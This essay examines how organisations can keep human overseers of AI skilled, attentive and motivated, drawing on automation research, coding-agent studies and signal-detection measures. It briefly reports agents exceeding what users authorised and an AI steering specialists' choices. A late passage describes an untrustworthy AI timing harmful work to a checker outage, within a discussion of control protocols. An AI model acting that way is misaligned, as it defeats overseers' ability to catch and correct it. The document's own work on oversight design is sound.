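# Keeping People Willing and Able to Oversee AI When Their Labor Is No Longer Needed

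## Why overseers may lose both the reason and the ability to watch

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system's work, with the power to correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise that a person checks the AI's output before a customer sees it. Until recently, the people checking had usually learned the work by doing it for a living, and the AI's frequent mistakes gave them a reason to keep looking. As AI improves, people get less practice doing the work themselves and see fewer mistakes when they check it.

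Software development is an early example of this change. In *I don't write code anymore* (2026), Jason McCreary, a programmer for 25 years, describes how he handed his work over to AI within a single year. In late 2025 he let AI write small pieces of code, read every line and often threw the result away. In early 2026 he wrote the tests and let AI write code that passed them. By spring AI wrote both, and he read the code before accepting it. He reports finding "rough edges", places where the code did not look like his own, and he came to think that correcting them took a lot of effort for very little value. By summer he had stopped reading the code. AI now writes the code, writes the tests and reviews the changes, while automatic checks and further AI agents told to look for flaws have replaced his own reading. He trusts that he can fix whatever breaks. He gives no count of faults, so we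 can't tell from his account whether the code got better or worse.

Another experienced engineer, Simon Willison, writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) that he stopped reviewing every line because coding agents (AI programs that write and run code with little guidance) kept getting straightforward jobs right. He also warns that each success nobody watched closely raises the chance of trusting the agents at the wrong moment.

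Both accounts come from people who volunteered their own stories, but a survey offers similar evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-seven percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and respondents' confidence is a poor measure of how well they understand the code.

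### Approving an output and overseeing a system

Whether McCreary still oversees anything depends on what counts as oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its causal role. A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce an output without their contribution, and "on the loop" when the process runs by itself but they can prevent, change or override the output. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A computer that acts only if someone approves has a person in the loop, while one that gives someone a short time to veto has a person on the loop. Older scales of automation put these two arrangements one step apart, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind.

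Approval given out of habit protects nobody, so Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom an organization has systematically prepared and who is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A supervisor who watches well but approves nothing may meet this definition even if a clerk who must click "approve" on every decision may not. One person can be both approver and overseer, but then has to judge a process that he or she is also running.

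Overseers on the loop can act at different times. In synchronous oversight, they watch live and can stop an output before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, they read logs or audits afterwards and correct what the system will do next. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the taxonomy to eight university tutors who read records of students' chats with an AI learning assistant. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues class this as asynchronous and expect such work to spread because it can handle larger volumes. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves. McCreary was a gate in the spring, but by the summer he had moved to setting limits and repairing breakages. That can be oversight under this taxonomy, provided he keeps inspecting results and adjusting the limits.

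*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also considers the organization around the overseer. Its framework separates the task layer (the AI system, its users and the rules they work under) from the oversight layer (the people, tools and procedures that monitor the task layer and intervene in it). Oversight can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. It can be systemic, as when a developer tracks results across many patients and retrains the model. It can also concern compliance, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders the retraining. In all three settings, people repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

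Monitoring works only if overseers receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, an understanding of the situation, and a feasible action whose downsides are acceptable. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a harder standard to meet than having a human present. They tried a template based on the framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The trials tested whether the template helps people plan oversight, but did not measure how much harm that oversight prevents.

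### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits to explain why human oversight of machines was likely to run into trouble. The paper describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

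Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may in effect have become inexperienced. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions, which is a bad time to be out of practice. They also lose their knowledge of how the process behaves, because people retrieve what they use often. They can build that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Bainbridge therefore concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in human training.

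Two further points in the argument apply directly to AI. First, owners install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the system weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Second, Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later operators could not be expected to have. McCreary's confidence that he can repair what breaks similarly rests on 25 years of writing code by hand.

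Later research named the parts of this problem. *Automation complacency* is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, because it usually works. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Deskilling* is losing a skill through lack of use after a machine takes over the work.

Bainbridge's paper draws on scattered studies, and not all of its argument applies to overseeing AI. Much of it concerns operators who have seconds or minutes to stabilize a physical process, whereas a programmer can often withdraw a faulty release and take time to think. Bainbridge grants that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The point about knowledge applies better, and engineers have made it themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers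 and interviewed 53 of them. Its report, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), describes a "paradox of supervision" in which supervising Claude takes the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may wear away. One engineer worried less about losing the skill for its own sake than about no longer being able to use AI safely. How much skill people actually lose remains in dispute, and some engineers were not worried. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed, and another rejected the worry because it assumes that coding will some day return to its old form.

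Weaker oversight also need not mean more harm. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* holds that capability and oversight risk rise together, but the number of errors that get through depends on both how often the AI errs and how often its overseer misses the errors. If a hypothetical AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and its overseer misses a fifth of the errors, 20 get through. If a better AI errs once in 1,000 cases and an overseer out of practice misses four fifths of the errors, fewer than one gets through on average. The worry about weaker oversight is therefore strongest where a single error can do great damage, where one flaw repeats across many copies of a system, or where the system hides its faults.

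### Skill, attention, motive and authority

Faas and colleagues, drawing on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), list four things oversight depends on: what overseers can know, what they can affect, whether they can keep their attention on the task, and what motivates them to do it. Someone who has to set up or judge a body of overseers can treat these as four separate points of failure.

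- Skill: could this person tell faulty work from sound work after looking properly?
- Attention: is the person in fact looking, and still looking an hour later?
- Motive: does the person have a reason to make the effort when it seldom turns anything up?
- Authority: can the person get the information, stop the system and make the decision stick?

McCreary's case shows why the differences matter. If a client wanted him to oversee the code again and paid for a month of programming by hand, that would refresh his skill. But he stopped reading the code while his skill was intact, so a lack of skill cannot have been the cause. Paying him to read would give him a motive, but Bainbridge cites studies of watchkeeping in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Software that forced him to stop at each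 change might hold his attention. It would do little for a successor who had never learned to program, because they would not recognize errors in the changes they looked at.

He already has authority, since the projects are his own, but overseers elsewhere may lack it. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) accepts that people need not read every line but wants a person to own each decision to ship. If that person cannot judge the code, their approval is only a formality. It is no better to hold a skilled and willing reviewer responsible without giving them the power to delay a release. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of control.

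Motive is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a failure of motive can look like a considered choice. Martin (2026), a developer who reviewed code by hand for years and is still free to do so, writes in *Human PR Review Is Next* that "It isn't safe to stop reading code," but stops anyway to keep the speed already gained in writing it. Martin keeps other checks, including writing the requirements and trying out the finished product as a user would, but no training course would bring back the reading. Bainbridge describes an opposite case at an automated plant, where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process back to manual. Some people want to use a skill they have, so skill can strengthen motive, and the loss of one may speed the loss of the other.

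### How far the premise holds

Employers still need human labor. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That rate makes the job market look somewhat stronger than it is, because it fell as people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. A labor force can shrink for many reasons besides AI, and one economist Rainey quotes took the report as a sign that the economy was at or near full employment. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that experiments support moving people from producing work to specifying and verifying it, but that this shift is barely visible yet in labor-market data.

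In some fields AI nevertheless does much of the work. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reported that Anthropic's tool Claude Code generates around 80% of the company's code. It also described a fault on Anthropic's website that affected every paying customer. No checker had caught the error, though it was plainly visible, and staff fixed it three days after a public complaint. The fault is weak evidence about the quality of AI code, since human-written websites break too.

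Noahpinion, an economist's newsletter, expects supervising AI to become the main human job within 10 or 20 years, because people will always know best what they want. It argues that AI cannot take over the checking entirely because the AI that checks has biases of its own. It cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which language models screening job applications preferred résumés that the same model had written. Researchers could cut that bias by about half, but people first had to decide that they did not want it. The newsletter also argues that as output becomes cheap and verification scarce, pay should rise for people who verify relative to those who produce.

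In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly argues from the history of technology that knowledge workers will come to resemble crane operators, who understand and control the machine that does the lifting. Writing code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and engineers still have to decide what to build and answer for the result. Employment of radiologists has grown despite a famous prediction that they would disappear, and employment of translators has held roughly steady. Narayanan limits the claim to a world without a sharp break, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and expects the reorganization of work to take decades.

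This evidence comes from years in which people still did most of the checking. McCreary and Martin have begun to hand over part of the checking too. The Noahpinion forecast is also weaker evidence that skilled oversight will last than it first appears, because in that forecast people keep their jobs by knowing what they want. A manager can know that and still be unable to find a flaw in a program or a proof.

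The other forecast is that human work loses all its economic value. Narayanan and Noahpinion both attribute this view to the AI industry and dispute it, and one of Anthropic's engineers expected AI to "end up doing everything". The reasoning is that an employer gains nothing by paying a person to do a job or check it if AI does both better and more cheaply. Economists answer that even if machines are better at everything, people can still find work where their disadvantage is smallest. But that principle doesn't guarantee how much the work will pay, and the wage might be too low to justify years of study.

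### When checking no longer earns a living

Society could still want human overseers in such a world. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved with automated systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, and that reason does not depend on the price of labor. But how people become overseers and why they do the work would change.

People now become programmers, radiologists or lawyers to earn a living, and an organization that needs someone to check AI in those fields can hire from among them. It pays for the checking but not for the ten or twenty years it took the checker to become competent. If the profession stops paying, students lose their reason to start training and practitioners lose their reason to keep their skills sharp. The oversight body then has to provide another reason, whether money, duty, interest or compulsion, and find someone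 to fund it.

The career path that turned beginners into experts would also disappear, and it is showing signs of strain while wages are still high. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Returns on intuition*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the company now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Firms that hire this way skip the entry-level jobs in which people used to acquire that intuition. One company's hiring does not establish a trend, and a firm can hire experienced people for years before they become scarce. But the people best able to teach unaided checking, and to write the tests that show whether a newcomer has learned it, are those who learned it on the job. An oversight body therefore has to start the teaching before they stop practising, whenever that happens.

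## Deciding which checks people should keep

An oversight body has limited attention, and a check that people do badly takes attention from other checks that need it. Its first task is to choose what people should review. A common choice is to have them approve single actions. For example, a coding agent stops before it runs a command or changes a file, and the user allows or refuses the action. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how well people do this.

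### How well people approve single actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran.

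The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated checker, a second AI model that reviews each action before it takes effect, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

People do much better when they expect threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test. The average player missed one threat in three, but players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands. The comparison is rough because people who choose to play such a game may know more than the average tester, but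 it suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have recognized the danger if they had been looking for it.

Similarly, Anthropic's usage data show that users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, so a low rejection rate isn't necessarily a failing. Users may also reject a sound plan because they changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. But a plan comes once, before the work begins, and concerns something the user has an opinion about. At some point, 62% of users have turned off the single-action prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

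The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify a change to it. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer working on a real customer database might check more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands testers refused, so some of the 143 refusals may have been luck.

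Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. These weaknesses could explain part of the gap between people and the checker, but probably not a gap as wide as 14% against 89%.

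### The case for taking people off these checks

Based on Anthropic's counts, using the testers as a second check behind the software would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automated checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. They refused about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were less effective on the commands where a second check was needed. The 5% figure is based on only six refusals, and more careful people would have caught more.

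Approvals also take time that people don't have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced.

Another objection is that approval prompts shift blame onto users without giving them the means to prevent harm. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. Like Gaube and colleagues, they argue that people can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. Companies tend to focus on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable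 account of what the agent has done. The user who clicks "approve" may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause.

Companies have begun to act on such arguments. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the automated checker as the default mode in current versions of Claude Code. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that only about 7% of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user.

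Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that interpretation, and experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

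Even Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The article describes the checker as a poor substitute for carefully reviewing every action, though the August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

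### What people are still needed for

Some reasons for keeping people in the process require them to judge each case correctly, while others require only that they have the power to decide.

**People must say what they want.** Anthropic's economic research describes coding work in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Greater accuracy doesn't qualify an AI to decide what to build, because the person's wishes are the standard for judging its work. Those wishes can be hard to infer. When engineers examined cases from the 17% that Anthropic's checker missed, they found that in most of them the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked for some code to be cleaned up had not given permission to overwrite its history. An AI may learn to predict such wishes well, but someone would still have to compare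 the predictions with what people want. People need authority to do this, but they need very little accuracy.

That authority can be empty, however. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent favored. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the specialists chose it 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

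Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, but the coin flip had decided most of the analysis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late weakens the safeguard against choosing a flattering analysis, but is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The agent might influence people less if they wrote down their own preference before seeing its choice.

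**AI checkers may share the errors of the AI they check.** People kept for this reason have to be accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes overlap, and more so among accurate models and models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI models as judges of other models' answers, found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

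A second model can be useful. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) reports that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the models' shared blind spot. The two papers disagree on how much changing supplier helps, perhaps because they used different tasks, but neither suggests that it makes errors independent.

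People's errors differ more from an AI's than another AI's do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, deception, unsafe agent plans and other matters. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, against 0.60 between two AI models. Groups of three people who voted on an answer were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which AI did poorly. People would have fewer errors to correct on tasks where the AI is nearly always right.

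This difference was hard to use. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues' methods for choosing between them did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever was more accurate overall. In one design, showing people the AI's suggestions reduced how often they were right when the AI was wrong, from 36.7% to 20.6%.

An earlier experiment had more success by giving people only the cases in which the AI was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checked the same 1,918 factual statements. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote among people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 statements where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Sending those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people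 could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same statements, which probably inflates the result a little. The method also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected, because people never see those cases.

An organization therefore can't assume that a person provides an independent view. It has to measure how often people catch errors that the checker misses, and Anthropic's testers would have failed by that measure.

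**Public decisions need someone answerable.** A minister can answer for a department without reading every letter it sends, but needs the power to find out what went wrong, stop it and put it right. Passi and Singh say organizations should specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand that it redo work or contest a result, and should give those people time for the job. Being answerable requires authority and information, but not the ability to find the error in each case. The official must still know when the system as a whole is failing, which may mean relying on other people who can judge individual cases.

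### Sorting a thousand actions

Anthropic's tool already sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Reading and searching go ahead without review. So do edits inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions go to the automated checker, and a person steps in if the checker blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. An oversight body can extend this sorting by also asking whether a person would notice an error.

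How well a person can check an AI's work depends heavily on what they can look at. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent was supposed to calculate each fruit fly's average speed and then average across the group. It used only one fly, and by chance the answer was close enough to pass. Anyone who checked only the result would have accepted it. In another task, a graph of a fly's left and right legs let a researcher see at a glance whether the analysis made sense, since the two lines should alternate. But the same analysis could be off by a single video frame and still look plausible.

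A selection procedure could run as follows:

1. Group the actions by kind, and ask whether the organization could undo a mistake before it hurts anyone. If so, use an automated checker.
2. For the rest, ask how much harm the worst mistake could do, including the same mistake repeated across many cases. Leave small harms to the automated checker too.
3. Test whether people can see the serious errors. Give them cases that the automated checker got wrong, with the time and information they would have on the job. Keep people on the check if they catch a useful share.
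4. Where people can't see the errors, change the action. Delay it, limit its size, make it reversible or stop the AI from doing it.
5. Add the decisions that need a person's authority, however accurate the AI is.

Suppose a city's housing office has AI agents that take 1,000 actions a day. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, which would mean eight a day at this office. Anthropic used an AI to make that estimate, and about half the actions were in software engineering, so a real office would have to do its own count. Apart from the 0.8%, the numbers in this example are invented.

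| Kind of action | Per day | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, calculating, drafting | 700 | None |
| Changing records the office can restore in time | 280 | Automated checker |
| Sending receipts and reminders | 5 | Automated checker |
| Paying large sums to landlords | 2 | Software compares account details, and the office holds the payment for a day |
| Ending a benefit because of income | 8 | Automated checker, and payments continue during any appeal |
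| Ending a benefit because of who lives in the home | 4 | A person |
| Giving a family's records to another agency | 1 | A person |

The receipts, payments and record transfer are the eight irreversible actions. The office could reverse the 12 benefit decisions, but a family might lose its home first, so those decisions also go through the later steps. In the office's test, caseworkers caught few of the checker's errors in long income calculations. They were much better at catching errors about who lives in a home, where they could weigh conflicting statements. The office therefore makes the income decisions easier to reverse instead of asking someone to approve calculations they can't check.

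The final list for human judgment is short:

- Who really lives in this home? (four cases a day)
- Does the other agency have a right to these records? (one case a day)
- What should the agents do when documents are missing? (whenever the rules change)
- Should the agents go on deciding income cases? (a named official, every month, with the power to suspend them)

The sorting may be wrong, so people should also examine a random sample of the other 995 actions afterwards. Checking ten a day would cover 2,500 actions in a year of 250 working days. If one action in 1,000 contained an error, that sample would include only two or three errors. Sampling can therefore expose common faults but will often miss rare ones.

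### When the list becomes too short

If ten caseworkers share the five individual cases, each decides one every two working days. If the AI is wrong in one such case in 100, each caseworker encounters about one error a year. Attention tends to fade when errors are that rare, and the caseworkers no longer get the daily practice that made them good at the job.

The procedure can then make the problem worse. The caseworkers passed the test in step 3 because they had spent years deciding every kind of case. If the office repeats the test after several years of five cases a day, they may fail it because the short list has eroded their skills. If the office then followed the procedure strictly, it would take the household cases away from them as well and lose the last people able to notice the checker's errors.

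Skill can also shift the best division of work toward people. Jain and colleagues found that as people got better at checking facts, AI help that had made them more accurate stopped doing so, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Before removing a check that people fail, an office that repeats its test should therefore ask how much they have practiced recently.

The caseworkers need practice deciding whole cases without the AI, and the office has to set aside paid time for that before it shortens the list. Giving them back the other 995 approvals would not give them this practice, because they would just be clicking "approve."

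## Setting the skill required and testing for it

The housing office can't decide how much practice its caseworkers need until it knows how skilled they have to be. Job titles and years of service don't help, because they don't reflect lost skill. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) offer a way to quantify the skill required. An organization chooses the share of errors its people must catch when the automated checker is unavailable, converts that share into a level of skill, and tests whether its people have it.

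### Hits, false alarms and d′

The share of errors a person catches is a poor measure of skill on its own, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they also refused 13.6% of safe ones, they couldn't tell the two apart at all. If they refused only 3% of safe ones, they could tell them apart to some extent, but they still approved most of the dangerous ones.

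Signal detection theory combines the two figures. The *hit rate* is the share of errors that a person flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the person flags by mistake. In the theory, each case gives the person an impression of how suspicious it is. Errors look more suspicious on average, but some sound cases look worse than some errors, so the person has to pick a threshold and flag everything above it. A lower threshold brings more hits and more false alarms together. *Detection sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the gap between the average error and the average sound case, measured in standard deviations:

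d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.645. Someone who catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Anthropic's testers would have a d′ of 0 if they refused 13.6% of safe commands, and about 0.8 if they refused 3%.

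Two studies give a sense of scale for d′. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues asked certified airport screeners and students to find guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. The screeners had a d′ of 2.31 and the students 1.32. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs, which works out to a d′ of about 1.1.

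Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′, because the contributions of independent sources then add up. Averaging four independent readings halves the random error, which doubles d′ and quadruples its square, so each reading adds the same amount to the square. The squared d′ values of a person and a checker also add up if their errors are independent and the person weights each source properly. A person with a squared d′ of 2.71 and a checker with 6.25 could together reach 8.96, or a d′ of 2.99, which is enough to catch 91% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Shi and colleagues found that human and AI errors overlap, so a real pair would usually gain less.

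### From a target to a reserve

Some of a trained person's squared d′ comes from what an untrained person could also see. Gan and Gan set this baseline at 0.25 in their example, enough to catch about 13% of errors, and count only the rest as skill that can fade. A real organization would find its baseline by testing untrained people. In the baggage study, squared d′ was 1.7 for the students and 5.3 for the screeners, so the screeners' skill was the difference, about 3.6. The airport had selected its screeners, so training may not account for the whole difference.

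Suppose the housing office also runs its automated checker on the household cases and wants to know how skilled its caseworkers must be in case the checker fails. The rates of error, skill loss and training below are invented.

1. The office chooses a target. Four household cases a day make 1,000 a year, and the AI gets ten of them wrong. Catching 50% of errors would let five through in a year without the checker, and catching 90% would let one through. At a 5% false-alarm rate, caseworkers would also challenge about 50 sound decisions.
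2. It converts the target into skill. Catching 50% takes a d′ of 1.645. The square is 2.71, and subtracting the baseline leaves a skill of 2.46. Catching 90% takes a d′ of 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, which gives a skill of 8.31. The higher target needs more than three times the skill.
3. It allows for the time before help arrives. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to count, they have to get through the period in which the checker fails and the next three. They must therefore start with 8.31 ÷ 0.9³, which is 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4.
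4. It turns the reserve back into a test score. A skill of 11.4 means catching about 96% of errors on the day the checker fails.

Caseworkers who only just met the 90% target on that day would soon fall below it:

| Periods since the checker failed | Errors caught, starting skill 8.31 | Errors caught, starting skill 11.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 81% | 90% |

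The extra reserve isn't always necessary. If a training program already under way added 0.83 of skill each period, it would replace exactly what people lost, and the office could start at 8.31. The reserve can also be smaller if checking by hand during the outage quickly restores people's skill, or if the outage ends before the four periods are up. The reserve therefore depends on how long the checker's outages last, so its average uptime isn't enough to set the amount. Hour-long outages may never outlast the training delay, even if they are frequent, while a rare outage lasting months would.

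When caseworkers decide cases alone, each one has to reach the target, because a team can reach it on average even if one member misses half the errors.

### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Gan and Gan also simulated what organizations would do if they weighed the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. In the simulation, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time, and people lose 15% of their skill each period and work at a 5% false-alarm rate. The three simulated organizations differ only in the quality of their checker, and each has had a long period in which the checker worked.

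| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's own squared d′ | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| People's skill above the baseline | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught at the start of an outage | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods into the outage | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

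The organization with the best checker catches nearly everything until the checker fails, then does little better than untrained people would. It starts rebuilding immediately, so the gap mostly closes within ten periods.

An organization can make this choice without being careless, because skill costs money and adds little when the checker is good. While the checker is working, the first unit of skill would raise detection from about 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best. Over the long run, including outages, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. The organization with the best checker does worse only during outages, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%. Each organization here bears all the harm it causes, and one that bore only part of it would keep even less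 skill.

These results come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they don't measure how often real organizations let skill decline. Unaided performance has weakened under automation in colonoscopy and aviation, but those records don't show whether this mechanism was the cause.

The result also depends on people and the checker being substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by turning up evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, a checker can also do this if it is weak and the organization tolerates very few false alarms (fewer than about 2.3%). Neither people nor the checker then have enough evidence to catch many errors alone, so each makes the other more useful. Cheap training could also preserve skill regardless of the checker. And if people's skill mattered only when the checker was down, a better checker would not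 by itself make that skill less valuable.

An organization can avoid the trap by committing to a minimum level of skill, such as catching at least 50% of errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this doesn't raise the combined cost of errors, practice and training with the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it raises that cost by about 15%. Setting a minimum also doesn't require estimating how likely an outage is, which is hard to do from a short history.

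That advantage matters most if the AI might be trying to get harmful work past its overseers. An AI that could choose when to act would do so at the start of an outage, when the organization with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors. Some proposals for controlling untrustworthy AI have people audit a few suspicious outputs and assume that an audit always exposes an attack. Gan and Gan replace that assumption with the auditors' measured skill. Auditors would need a skill of 15.5 to catch 99% of attacks without the checker, more than six times the level at the organization with the middle checker. Even that skill would not be enough if the AI chose a kind of error that nobody had trained or tested for.

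### Building the test

To find out how people would do in an outage, the office has to test them with only the information they would have during one. The test should include unfamiliar kinds of cases, since a checker may fail because the work has changed. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and note that a poorly designed screen can make people miss a sign of trouble by hiding it or showing it too briefly. A low d′ may therefore call for a better screen instead of more training.

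Tests need to include cases that people have not seen before. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports a test of certified screeners on weapons and other banned items. Half of the items came from the airport's own training system and half were new. Screeners caught 79% of the familiar items but only 58% of the new ones, with a false alarm rate of 9%. Their average sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.25 to 1.63. An office that reused its training cases as a test could badly overestimate its reserve.

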